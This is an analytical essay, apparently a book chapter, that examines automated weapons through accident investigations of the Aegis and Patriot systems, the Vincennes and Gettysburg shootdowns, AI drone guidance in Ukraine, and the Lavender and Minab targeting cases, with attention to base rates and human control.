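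## Accident investigations: Aegis and Patriot air defences

Air-defence crews have the most experience of loading doctrine into weapons, because their targets leave them so little time. A missile flying at 600 knots covers the last ten nautical miles to a ship in a minute, and noticing it, identifying it and getting permission to fire could take a sailor most of that minute. The US Navy's answer was Aegis, a system of radar, computers and missiles for its warships. The Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as automated "from detection to kill" and dates the first test model of its radar to 1973. Naval mines are older, but their triggers are usually fixed once they are laid, while a captain can approve new rules for Aegis on every patrol.

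Most public evidence on how such rules work in combat comes from accident investigations. Investigators can sometimes use a ship's recordings to reconstruct a crew's error in combat second by second. But they investigate only after something has gone wrong, so they rarely see cases where the same crew made the right decision using the same rules.

### Rules that a captain approves

Aegis crews write doctrine statements, which are if-then rules that make the system react in a set way when a track (the symbol for an object that the radar is following) meets certain conditions. Despite the name, an active doctrine statement leaves nothing to judgement. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for the manuals of Navy combat systems, describes people inserting doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions".

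The cruiser USS Vincennes had several such rules active on the day it shot down an airliner in 1988. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) lists them, with some figures blacked out. One made the system request an identification code from nearby tracks once a minute. Another labelled an unidentified object "assumed enemy" if it was at least 30 miles away, above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Others alerted an operator when an aircraft was inbound at 45 to 55 miles or at 15 to 30 miles. None of the rules the Navy has made public for that day would have fired a weapon.

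How much the system does by itself depends on its mode. The specification distinguishes manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), most Aegis modes require a person to act before a missile leaves the ship, but in one, called Auto-Special, the system fires at whatever matches the active statements unless somebody stops it.

Captains also write orders for their crews. The U.S. Navy's *Battle Orders*, a set of training slides, advises a captain to state in them how freely the officer in charge of the operations room may release weapons. It adds that pre-planned responses help a crew that must move quickly from peace to combat. On Vincennes, only the captain and the officer in that post could release weapons.

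### The Vincennes and Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that served both airliners and fighters. The flight left 27 minutes late. Seven minutes after take-off, two missiles from the ship hit the Airbus about eight nautical miles away, killing all 290 people aboard.

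The ship's tapes recorded the system's data and the button presses of most operators. The investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the tapes with what the crew remembered and had reported.

| | On the tapes | In the crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | Mode III, which any aircraft can send | Mode II, which the crew linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Height shortly before launch | More than 12,000 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
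| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |

The wrong code probably came from the airfield. The sailor responsible for identification had selected the aircraft as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the area his equipment was checking for codes stayed near Bandar Abbas unless he moved it by hand. Unusual atmospheric conditions could carry signals a long way that day, so the equipment may have picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground. The sailor announced an F-14, another sailor typed the label onto the large display, and others in the room began to treat the identification as settled.

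The captain received correct reports of the aircraft's height until it was about 15 miles away, some 20 seconds before he turned the firing key. Then a petty officer began calling out that it was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. The investigators considered that he might have misread the display, or called out ranges that others took for heights. Navy doctors who studied the case proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what he already expects.

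The captain, Will Rogers, was watching the gunboats and relied on an experienced officer beside him for the air picture. The large shared displays couldn't show an aircraft's height. The officer could have checked it on the console in front of him but didn't, and later explained that data didn't mean anything to him because he reacted to people he had worked with and knew to be reliable.

Rogers had moved this officer from the usual air-defence post to get better advice. The replacement hadn't completed his qualification for the post, and General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the change had removed a second check. Three other sailors also believed the aircraft was descending, but nobody could establish that they had reached this view independently. Clausewitz had warned of this situation, in which each false report supports the last.

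Some of the memories were formed even later. One sailor recalled the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles away. The tapes show it falling through that height 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

One officer on Vincennes stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. On the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, two men recalled identifying the track as a regular airline flight. Their captain judged that it did not threaten his ship, partly because of its course and partly because he doubted that an F-14 could do much damage to a ship.

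### Which evidence should have mattered

Rogers gave more than a dozen reasons for thinking that the aircraft was hostile. Many of them fitted an airliner about as well as a fighter, so they would barely change the odds in the calculation described earlier. The aircraft was heading straight for the ship, but the ship had manoeuvred to within a mile of the centre line of a civil airway, where any airliner on that route would have seemed to approach it. The ship detected no radar signals from the aircraft. An F-14 may attack with its radar off, but the Airbus was climbing at an angle that hid its weather radar. The aircraft didn't answer warnings, but an airline pilot busy with take-off probably wasn't listening on the distress frequency.

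The aircraft's late departure and its position, three to four miles off the centre line of a 20-mile-wide airway, were weak evidence that it was a fighter. The reported Mode II code and the reported descent were stronger evidence, but both reports were wrong.

The base rate also made an airliner more likely. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf every week, or some 22,000 since the last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship, on 2 February. That ratio makes this aircraft look safer than it should have, because few of those airliners took off towards a warship in the middle of a gunfight, and Iranian fighters had threatened American ships during a battle in April. Still, Rogers' list includes nothing about how common airliners were.

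The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only what the system showed. Crist wrote that the report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that either error was critical. He argued that without the F-14 label, the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

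If Crowe is right, the problem lies in how the airliner got that label. Standing orders told the ships to give it to every track that originated in Iran. The ships therefore presumed from the start that the airliner was an enemy, and its crew had seven minutes to show otherwise without knowing they needed to. Crist had the order corrected. An order like this works much like a doctrine statement, even though a sailor applies it by hand.

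Firing the missiles took several steps and more than one person. The operator preparing them pressed the same request button more than 20 times while a colleague struggled with the authorisation sequence. The delay gave nobody a reason to reconsider, because none of the steps required anyone to check that the target was the right one.

Fogarty's view is sometimes taken as an argument for more automation, and it is a good argument on the question of the aircraft's altitude. Aegis wouldn't have labelled an airliner flying at 380 knots an enemy under the rule for high, fast objects. But if a captain had approved a broader rule, such as one for any aircraft from Iran that ignored warnings and came within 20 miles, Aegis would have shot down Flight 655 even if nobody had misread a screen.

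The American armed forces were investigating themselves, which is a reason to trust the recordings more than the report's conclusions. The report found no negligence and held that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly near a battle. It also said that Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters during the gunfight, although the crew's first warning to the aircraft placed the ship in international waters. Without the recordings, the crew's account might have been accepted. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first announcement, that the aircraft was diving outside its air corridor, with Fogarty's finding that it was climbing inside one.

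The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that nobody faced discipline and that the Navy planned to change the displays and give operators psychological tests. Fogarty also wanted the identification equipment to follow the selected track automatically. He recommended live-missile exercises in which some of the approaching drones behaved like airliners.

### Patriot in 2003

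Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based system against aircraft and missiles. According to MIT Technology Review, the system's computers classify tracks by type and display the results as icons, and the system exchanges coded identification signals with friendly aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, although batteries could defend themselves against *anti-radiation missiles*, which home in on a radar.

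On the night of 22 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April two Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reports that the system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

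The Patriot system misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. According to the British defence ministry's accident summary, the software's criteria were based on the many anti-radiation missiles in use worldwide, so they were much broader than Iraq required. An aircraft descending towards its base near the battery could meet those criteria. The Patriot crew thought a missile was heading for their radar and had very little time to decide whether to fire.

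Two checks could have corrected the label, but both failed. The aircraft's identification system didn't respond, which The Register (2004) links to a "system error". The ministry also found that the troops were inexperienced and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the Tornado. Their training had focused on typical threats rather than spotting false alarms.

The F/A-18 shootdown described in *Army of None* is more troubling for anyone designing a weapon with several modes. Patriot crews saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready" as a precaution. Because the battery was in automatic mode, making the launchers ready was enough to let it fire, so the officer had in effect ordered it to shoot without intending to.

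The board noted that there was often too little data to determine the causes, but it identified three weaknesses. The coded identification system "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had managed to fix it. A battery could be "very much alone", connected to little besides its battalion headquarters. Patriot also operated largely automatically, and its crews were trained to trust the software. That would have suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were in the air.

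### Four thousand friends for every enemy

During the 30-day campaign, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board puts the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1, eight times the 500 to 1 ratio used earlier to illustrate base rates.

A classifier that caught every missile but mislabelled 1 friendly flight in 4,000 would raise about 10 false alarms alongside the 9 real ones, so slightly more than half of its alarms would be for friendly aircraft. For 95 per cent of alarms to be correct, it could mislabel only about 1 friendly flight in 87,000.

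With 60 batteries, each flight could also pass several radars, and the board estimates that batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. The system hit all or nearly all of its real targets, and two shootdowns in millions of observations is a tiny error rate. An honest report on Patriot's reliability could use either that rate or a figure of 18 per cent, because 2 of the 11 objects in the board's account were friendly aircraft and the other 9 were missiles.

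Neither figure is the software's own false-alarm rate. Crews may have seen other friendly aircraft wrongly labelled and held fire, and those cases would not appear among the shootdowns. If there were many, the software was less reliable than it appears from the shootdowns, and the crews were better at catching its errors. The right remedy depends on how many there were, and the board's summary doesn't give the numbers needed to tell.

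The board recommended more operator control, better identification, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Corridors change the base rate rather than the classifier, because nearly every aircraft inside one is friendly. But an enemy who learns where the corridors are can use them too. The Vincennes investigators feared that Iranian fighters might use civil airways in the same way.

### The job left to the crew

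Giving operators more control helps only if they can use it. The US Army psychologist John Hawley, who studied this question for years, concluded in CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017) that automation had turned Patriot crews from operators into supervisors without preparing them for the change. A supervisor spends most of a shift watching a system that needs no intervention, then has seconds to decide whether it is wrong. People are poor at staying alert for rare events, and learning the controls doesn't teach them when to distrust an icon on the screen.

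An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) supports him. Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for the previous 12 years, and some of the skills needed to track everything else in the sky had "atrophied". The briefing also called for air-defence controllers to be able to talk directly to aircraft.

A Patriot crew in 2003 also had less reason to check its software than the West Point cadets had to check their adviser, because the software was probably right about almost every object. Hawley recommends training supervisors deeply enough to make them experts. This is expensive, and it reduces the savings in skilled staff that often make automation attractive.

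The tests also had to change, because a test with only missiles as targets can't show whether a system would fire on friendly aircraft. In a statement on the incidents, the U.S. Army (2004) listed improvements to Patriot's hardware, software and procedures. But a year later DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, still said that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulations with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

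### The Gettysburg shoots at its own jets

The Navy had another accident 36 years after Vincennes. Early on 22 December 2024 local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier had launched its first strikes on the Houthis in Yemen hours earlier, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles. Two F/A-18s were coming in to land when Gettysburg identified them as missiles and fired at them.

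The first crew saw a missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. Both crew members were later rescued. A minute later, the second crew watched another missile leave the ship. The pilot switched on his afterburners with a hand on the ejection handle, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that commanders saw what was happening too late for a call of "Bittersweet", the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire, to help.

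The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes from the Navy's investigation, published a year after the shootdown. The investigation describes almost every source of information failing together. The identification system had failed on and off for much of the voyage, and the people on watch didn't know it wasn't working. The data link that shares aircraft positions had dropped out repeatedly in the hours before. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems of its own. Some calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

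These failures weren't independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities would make the accident seem less likely than it was. Poor reporting aboard the ship hid several faults at once. The identification fault was also partly in software, and the Navy later found it "across the board" on its warships, which makes it a real example of the correlated failure described earlier.

The ship had also hardly practised with the carrier, although it was the group's air-defence commander. Gettysburg had spent 7 of the previous 45 days with the group, had rejoined it three days before the attack, and had taken no part in planning the strikes from which such aircraft would return.

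The investigators still blamed the captain. They called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent" because he had been in a position to understand the faults and reduce their effect. In 1988, by contrast, the system worked and the investigators found that the captain had acted prudently. The two inquiries suggest that an official finding of blame is a poor guide to what caused an accident, though two cases 36 years apart aren't enough to show a change of policy.

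The Navy says it has since spent over $55 million correcting Aegis and has started 15 training initiatives. According to U.S. Fleet Forces Command, the investigation was independent and appropriate people were held accountable. Outsiders can't check the claim about accountability because the Navy has withheld the people's names and details of any punishments.

### Does organisation explain the difference?

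Scharre argues that the Navy has handled automation more safely than the Army did in 2003, mainly for organisational reasons. Aegis crews treat the machine as carrying out the captain's intentions. They write, test and argue over its rules, whereas Patriot crews had learned to trust a system that others had set up. The public record supports much of this contrast.

| | Navy, with Aegis | Army, with Patriot in 2003 |
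|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | The captain approves doctrine statements and battle orders | Missile criteria were part of the software |
| What crews practised | Attacks by aircraft, missiles and small boats | Mainly ballistic missiles |
| How the system came to fire | On Vincennes, by a key and several steps at consoles | By a largely automatic procedure |
| Help at hand | Usually other ships and radar aircraft | Sometimes only a battalion headquarters |

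Local control of the rules lets a captain who knows that an airway crosses his patrol area narrow a rule that same day, whereas the board thought that giving Patriot's operators more control would require new software, displays and training. But local control also allows mistakes, as when Rogers used his freedom to reorganise his operations room and weakened the check on the air picture.

The Navy's training appears weaker on closer inspection. Before Vincennes reached the Gulf, its crew practised distinguishing 17 attacking aircraft from other traffic. They relied mainly on a secure code that only friendly military aircraft carry, which is no help in recognising an airliner. The ship also missed two exercises designed for the Gulf because it deployed early. In Filipoff's *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4*, a naval writer complains more broadly that scripted training can hide a decline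 in technical skill.

Comparing only accidents caused by automation will also make the Navy look safer than comparing all shootdowns of friendly or civilian aircraft. Vincennes and Gettysburg both fired because their captains decided to, while the two Patriot shootdowns had more to do with software that misidentified aircraft. Keeping a person in charge of firing may protect a ship against a bad rule, but it did not prevent the captains' errors of judgement on these two ships.

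Differences in setting could explain much of the rest. A Patriot battery in 2003 had little warning of ballistic missiles, many friendly aircraft overhead and often poor communications. A warship with a carrier group usually has more time and more sources of information. The cruiser Gettysburg lost those advantages when missiles and friendly jets arrived together while its identification equipment was failing. It was then in much the same position as the Patriot batteries and made much the same mistake, which suggests that organisation is not the whole explanation.

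Poor organisation is a plausible explanation for the Gettysburg accident. Investigators said the ship was not well organised that night, and a crew that had trained with the carrier and reported faults might have held fire. Defenders of Scharre's argument can therefore say that the accident doesn't refute it, but if they count every accident as a lapse of organisation, no accident could count against the argument.

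The comparison requires rates, calculated from how many friendly flights each system tracked, how many it labelled wrongly, and how often somebody caught the error in time. The board's figure of 41,000 sorties is a starting point for Patriot, but there is no equivalent public figure for Aegis. The data may exist, since the tapes from Vincennes recorded both the labels on tracks and the operators' button presses. Investigators would have to study such recordings from uneventful days too.

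## Observation of current wars: what autonomy does under jamming and deception

Munitions in Ukraine routinely lose their radio links, as the one above the road did before anyone could decide about the vehicle. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) reports that Russia and Ukraine build several million drones a year, and that jamming has made countless drones fall short of their targets. The war provides evidence of how the software performs against an enemy trying to defeat it, which laboratories and accident inquiries can't, but almost everyone who counts the results has a stake in them.

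### Why jamming leads to automatic guidance

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot wearing video goggles flies into the target. Video and commands travel by radio, so the pilot loses control when a jammer drowns the signal in noise. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 2024 that jammers, which once protected only the most valuable equipment, had become common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles. Many take effect only in the last few hundred metres of the drone's flight, where the pilot most needs control. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) adds that hills block the signal, that it can arrive two or three seconds late, and that Ukrainian jammers also disrupt Ukrainian drones.

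With *automatic final guidance*, a drone can keep steering towards its target even if jamming cuts the radio link. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target in the video and locks the software on to it, often from about a kilometre away. The software then tracks the object from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it.

By then the pilot has decided what the object is, whether it is lawful to attack and whether it is worth a drone. The software locates the object in each new image and steers the drone towards it, but does not judge whether the attack is lawful. The pilot can still adjust the course while the link holds, but nobody can call off the attack if it fails. A drone flying at 60 km/h takes a minute to cover a kilometre, which is long enough for a crew to climb out and surrender.

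Some software also influences which object the drone hits. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Pavlov and Hunder that his system has a memory of cars, motorcycles and other objects. If he marks a point from 2 or 3 kilometres away, the system moves the mark onto the car. This makes up for a shaky hand and a grainy picture, but if two vehicles are close together, it could move the mark onto the wrong one.

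Ukraine maintains that a person must make every decision to strike, but this is harder to confirm for the Hornet, an American-made loitering munition with a range of more than 200 km. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a single unnamed defence source, who said Ukraine had used that number in three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting. A reference work from the same publisher, Janes, describes the Hornet's tracker as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously. If nobody approves the individual target, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. But the tracker's capabilities don't show how crews use it.

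Automation has also spread to drones that fly much further. In 2025 CSIS found that pilots still largely hand-flew the final approach of the Lyutyi, a drone reportedly behind most successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) relays a newer description from the Ukrainian defence ministry, in which the drones navigate by comparing the ground below with stored satellite pictures, then switch from manual to automatic control for the final approach.

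DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025), drawing on an investigation by the Kyiv Independent, reports that full autonomy is years away because small drones can carry so little computing power. The same limit affects how a drone handles uncertainty. For example, running ten versions of a recogniser and comparing their outputs takes about ten times as much computing as running one.

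### How much the hit rate improves

Most published figures on the drones' success come from people who fly, buy or sell them. CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) repeats claims that developers made to an American magazine, and UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026) gives totals announced by the commander of Ukraine's drone forces.

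| Success rate | What it covers | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 10–15% | Most missions with small, cheap FPV drones | Front-line operators, in CSIS |
| 30–50% | Highly skilled pilots | Front-line operators, in CSIS |
| 70–80%, up from 10–20% | Drones with automatic guidance | Interviews with officials and makers, in CSIS |
| 80% | Drones with AI | Developers, in Euromaidan Press |
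| 43% | All strike missions of the drone forces, autumn 2026, with any kind of guidance | 188,145 targets hit in 435,700 missions, in UNIAN |

Developers and officials have reason to report high success rates, because developers want to sell drones and officials want allies to pay for them. Front-line commanders reported mixed results, according to Euromaidan Press. CSIS also states that crews now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, but this mostly repeats the figures in the table, since one hit in eight or nine attempts is a success rate of about 12 per cent.

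Differences in crew skill make the comparison even harder. Kunertova and Herzog (2024), in *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies Transform, but Do Not Lift, the Fog*, report hit rates of 10 to 15 per cent in new units whose commanders were appointed through political connections, and as high as 70 or 80 per cent in expertly trained ones. They attribute this gap to skill, but it is as large as the one CSIS attributes to guidance. If the best units got the new equipment first, some of the improvement came from their pilots' skill. A fair test would randomly assign the same crews drones with and without automatic guidance, and none of these sources describes such a test.

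A success rate also depends on which flights it includes. Suppose jamming or bad weather brings down half the drones before the pilot can lock on, and 80 per cent of the rest hit their targets. The manufacturer can truthfully report an 80 per cent success rate even though only 40 per cent of the drones launched hit anything.

The 43 per cent figure for autumn 2026 has different problems, because it mixes all kinds of guidance and one mission may hit several targets. UA.News' *Defense forces have struck more than 2 million enemy targets with drones* (2026) reports that specialists verify every hit recorded in Delta, the army's digital map of the battlefield, which makes it harder to invent hits. But according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Fedorov*, units earn points for each confirmed hit and exchange them for drones and other equipment, so they have a reason to log every success and to claim doubtful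 ones.

Automatic guidance probably helps a good deal under jamming, since armies kept buying it after a poor start. In early 2024, Breaking Defense reported no measurable effect from AI drones on either side, and the Russians had apparently switched off automatic guidance on their Lancet munition. A year later, Breaking Defense reported an analyst's estimate that Ukraine wanted AI guidance in at least half the drones it bought in 2025, up from 0.5 per cent. Trench Art dates large-scale use to 2025 on FPV drones and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. This adoption is decent evidence that the technology is useful, but it doesn't show that hit rates rose fourfold.

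None of these rates measures how often drones hit the wrong target. If a pilot mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier and the drone hits it, the guidance software has worked as intended, and the strike could be counted as a success.

### Has technology cleared the fog in Ukraine?

Kunertova and Herzog tested the broader hope that technology would reduce uncertainty. They looked for a clearer balance of forces, which would make the winner easier to predict, and a clearer view of the battlefield. They gathered published evidence on four technologies and compared what people had expected with what happened.

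Small drones gave soldiers live pictures and a cheap way to strike precisely, but they failed in bad weather and couldn't hold ground. Phones and commercial satellites supplied far more information than armies used to have, but some of it was mislabelled or faked, and the companies kept control of their services. SpaceX, for example, would not let Ukraine use its Starlink satellites for drone strikes over Crimea. AI sorted this material and recognised objects, but decoys could fool it. Hypersonic missiles mostly added confusion. Russia presented the Kinzhal as a new, unstoppable kind of weapon, but it was a modified ballistic missile, and Ukraine shot down seven with an old Patriot system.

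Kunertova and Herzog conclude that the new technologies changed the fog of war without lifting it, and thickened it in some respects. They support the first half of this conclusion well, for instance by describing how drones made the battlefield more transparent than ever and how both sides responded by spreading out and deceiving each other.

The claim that the fog got thicker is weaker, partly because "fog" covers several kinds of uncertainty. Exaggerated publicity about the Kinzhal misled journalists and governments more than front-line soldiers. If both armies get drones, every platoon sees further, but the outcome of the war can remain as uncertain as before. Kunertova and Herzog didn't measure uncertainty before and after a technology arrived, and their paper dates from 2024, before automatic guidance became common.

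Later reports fit the more modest conclusion. UNIAN describes a strip up to 30 km wide along the front where any movement is visible from the air. But a drone can detect a moving vehicle without revealing who is inside.

### Decoys and short-lived advantages

Both armies use inflatable tanks and fake guns as decoys. CSIS reports in one place that AI software counters decoys and in another that decoys confuse both recognition software and people. Both can be true at different times, since software trained on last month's decoys may recognise them until the enemy changes the design. CSIS finds that engineers have to keep retraining their models on new images from the front.

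Russia also uses airborne decoys. According to *AI implementation and booby traps*, an account of a Ukrainian military briefing, cheap drones called Gerbera and Parodiya fly with the Shahed attack drones to distract air-defence crews. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* reports hit rates for the same month of 17 per cent for all launches and 28 per cent for drones meant to strike. Those rates imply that about 39 per cent of the launches were not strike drones.

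Decoys can make both sides' statistics misleading. They lower the attacker's hit rate per launch even when they work as intended, and shooting them down raises the defender's interception rate. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* reports that in one week of November 2026 Ukraine claimed to have stopped about 83 per cent of more than 1,900 drones, including decoys. The rate was 77 per cent for the new jet-powered Shaheds and 91 per cent for a group that combined ordinary Shaheds with decoys. These figures don't show how well the defences did against ordinary Shaheds alone.

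Any advantage tends to be brief. Skydio, an American manufacturer, built an earlier drone for places such as Iraq and Afghanistan, where jamming was rare. The drone used fixed radio frequencies and did badly in Ukraine in 2022. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times over the next two years while developing a replacement. Defences also become less effective, and Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming.

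Rapid change also makes testing harder. If developers update drone software every two weeks, as Petraeus and Flanagan report, crews will always have moved to a newer version by the time a month-long test ends. A shorter test may miss rare errors, and keeping an older version in use gives the enemy more time to study it.

### What units have changed

Soldiers now leave much of the fighting to drones. An officer quoted by UNIAN says infantry often act as observers and avoid direct combat. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns, but people controlled all of them remotely, so the attack changed tactics without increasing autonomy.

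Ground robots have since gained a little independence. The Ukrainian company Tencore makes a module that carries out pre-programmed actions when a robot loses its link and its position signal. Militarnyi's *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026) reports that combat units have received more than 20 of them, with 210 more on order. The 30 per cent saving in the headline comes from a commander's praise, relayed by the company's chief executive. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) describes a Ukrainian brigade's combat test of the module as a world first.

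When the module loses its link, it carries on. This default suits a robot delivering water, because the worst result is usually a lost robot, but it would be riskier for a weapon.

Air defence suits automation better because an attack drone has nobody on board. Diena.lt's *Ukraina giriasi nauja antidronų sistema* reports that a Ukrainian minister announced an interceptor that automates 95 per cent of the process and has passed combat trials near Kharkiv. An operator still picks the target and authorises the attack, so the decision that matters most for avoiding misidentification is in the 5 per cent that is not automated.

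Other claims describe only plans. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister who promoted much of this technology, has since left office and called for an "Army of Robots". He gave no evidence there that such an army exists, and most ground robots still need a person at the controls.

Russian practice is less well documented, and much of the public information comes from Ukraine. Pavlov and Hunder report that Russia also uses drones that lock on to a target. The Ukrainian briefing described Shaheds with AI and foreign-made electronics, but Ukraine may have reasons to make captured weapons look dangerous. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found in June 2025 that both sides used machine learning for limited tasks and had not reached full autonomy.

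Ukraine's points system may change practice more than any manual. The ministry can use it to see which units and technologies get results, and buy more of what works within weeks instead of waiting for new doctrine. But the system awards points for confirmed hits, so a pilot who turns away from a lorry because he suspects it is carrying wounded soldiers gets none.

### Lavender

Two disputed cases outside Ukraine concern software that helped people choose targets, not weapons that chose their own. They matter here because an autonomous weapon could receive its target list from such software.

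In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an account in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* of a system called Lavender. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. They said that Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000. A manual check of several hundred names had reportedly found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. After that, the sources said, officers approved names after about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

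The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must check independently that each target is lawful. The two accounts differ most on how people used the output. Only records of individual decisions could settle that, and the military hasn't published them.

If the officers' figure is right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names, or one in ten, were wrong. Not every person on the list was attacked, so this is not a count of deaths. The one-in-ten figure is also an average, and people who scored just above the cut-off were presumably less likely to be militants than those near 100. Lowering the cut-off to get more names would have added more of these doubtful cases.

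The check may have overstated how accurate the identifications were. Analysts could compare a name only with other intelligence, which might contain the same mistakes, and they had to decide who counted as a militant. According to Abraham's sources, the army also often bombed these men at home, so even a strike on a correctly identified man could kill his family.

### Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, 123 of them children, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

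The Pentagon hasn't released its inquiry. Most of what the public knows comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg, and other outlets repeat that report. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* attributes much the same account to the *Washington Post*. The agreement between these articles is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

The error began with old data about the school, which stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that satellite images had for years shown separating walls, a playground and sports markings. An analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

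People then missed several chances to catch the error. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the target-list work that could take hours in earlier wars. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess danger to civilians, and no one from those teams reviewed the site.

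AI's role is more disputed. Some staff relied on Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir later added a function that looks for such inconsistencies, which suggests that Maven hadn't been doing this well enough, though not that Palantir had promised it would.

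The school was on the target list because of a record that was years out of date, and people working in a hurry left it there. AI seems to have contributed by making that pace possible and by giving staff a reason to think a person or a system had already checked the target. The reporting doesn't show that Maven chose the school by itself. According to the US commander, people made the final decisions, but at Minab they evidently relied on the outdated record. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who saw in the strike a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

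The database had no way to show that an entry had become less certain with age. Suppose 1 in 200 military sites passes to civilian use each year. After ten years, about 50 entries in a list of 1,000 will be wrong, even if all were correct at the start. A recogniser that perfectly matches buildings to their entries will still lead a weapon to those 50 sites.

More automation might have helped here. NDTV reports that several targeting experts hope for automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps that would send any mismatch to a person. Unlike a second look at the same database, such a check would use independent information. Someone would still need time to deal with the mismatches.

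A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, because it was indiscriminate. The White House dismissed the UN body behind the mission and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The Trump administration had at first blamed Iran for the attack, until weapons analysts identified fragments of an American missile.

### The claim from Libya

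People sometimes cite Libya as the first place where an autonomous weapon attacked human beings. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued retreating convoys in 2020 with drones and other weapons, including the Turkish Kargu-2. The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon and said that its users had programmed such systems to attack without a data link to an operator.

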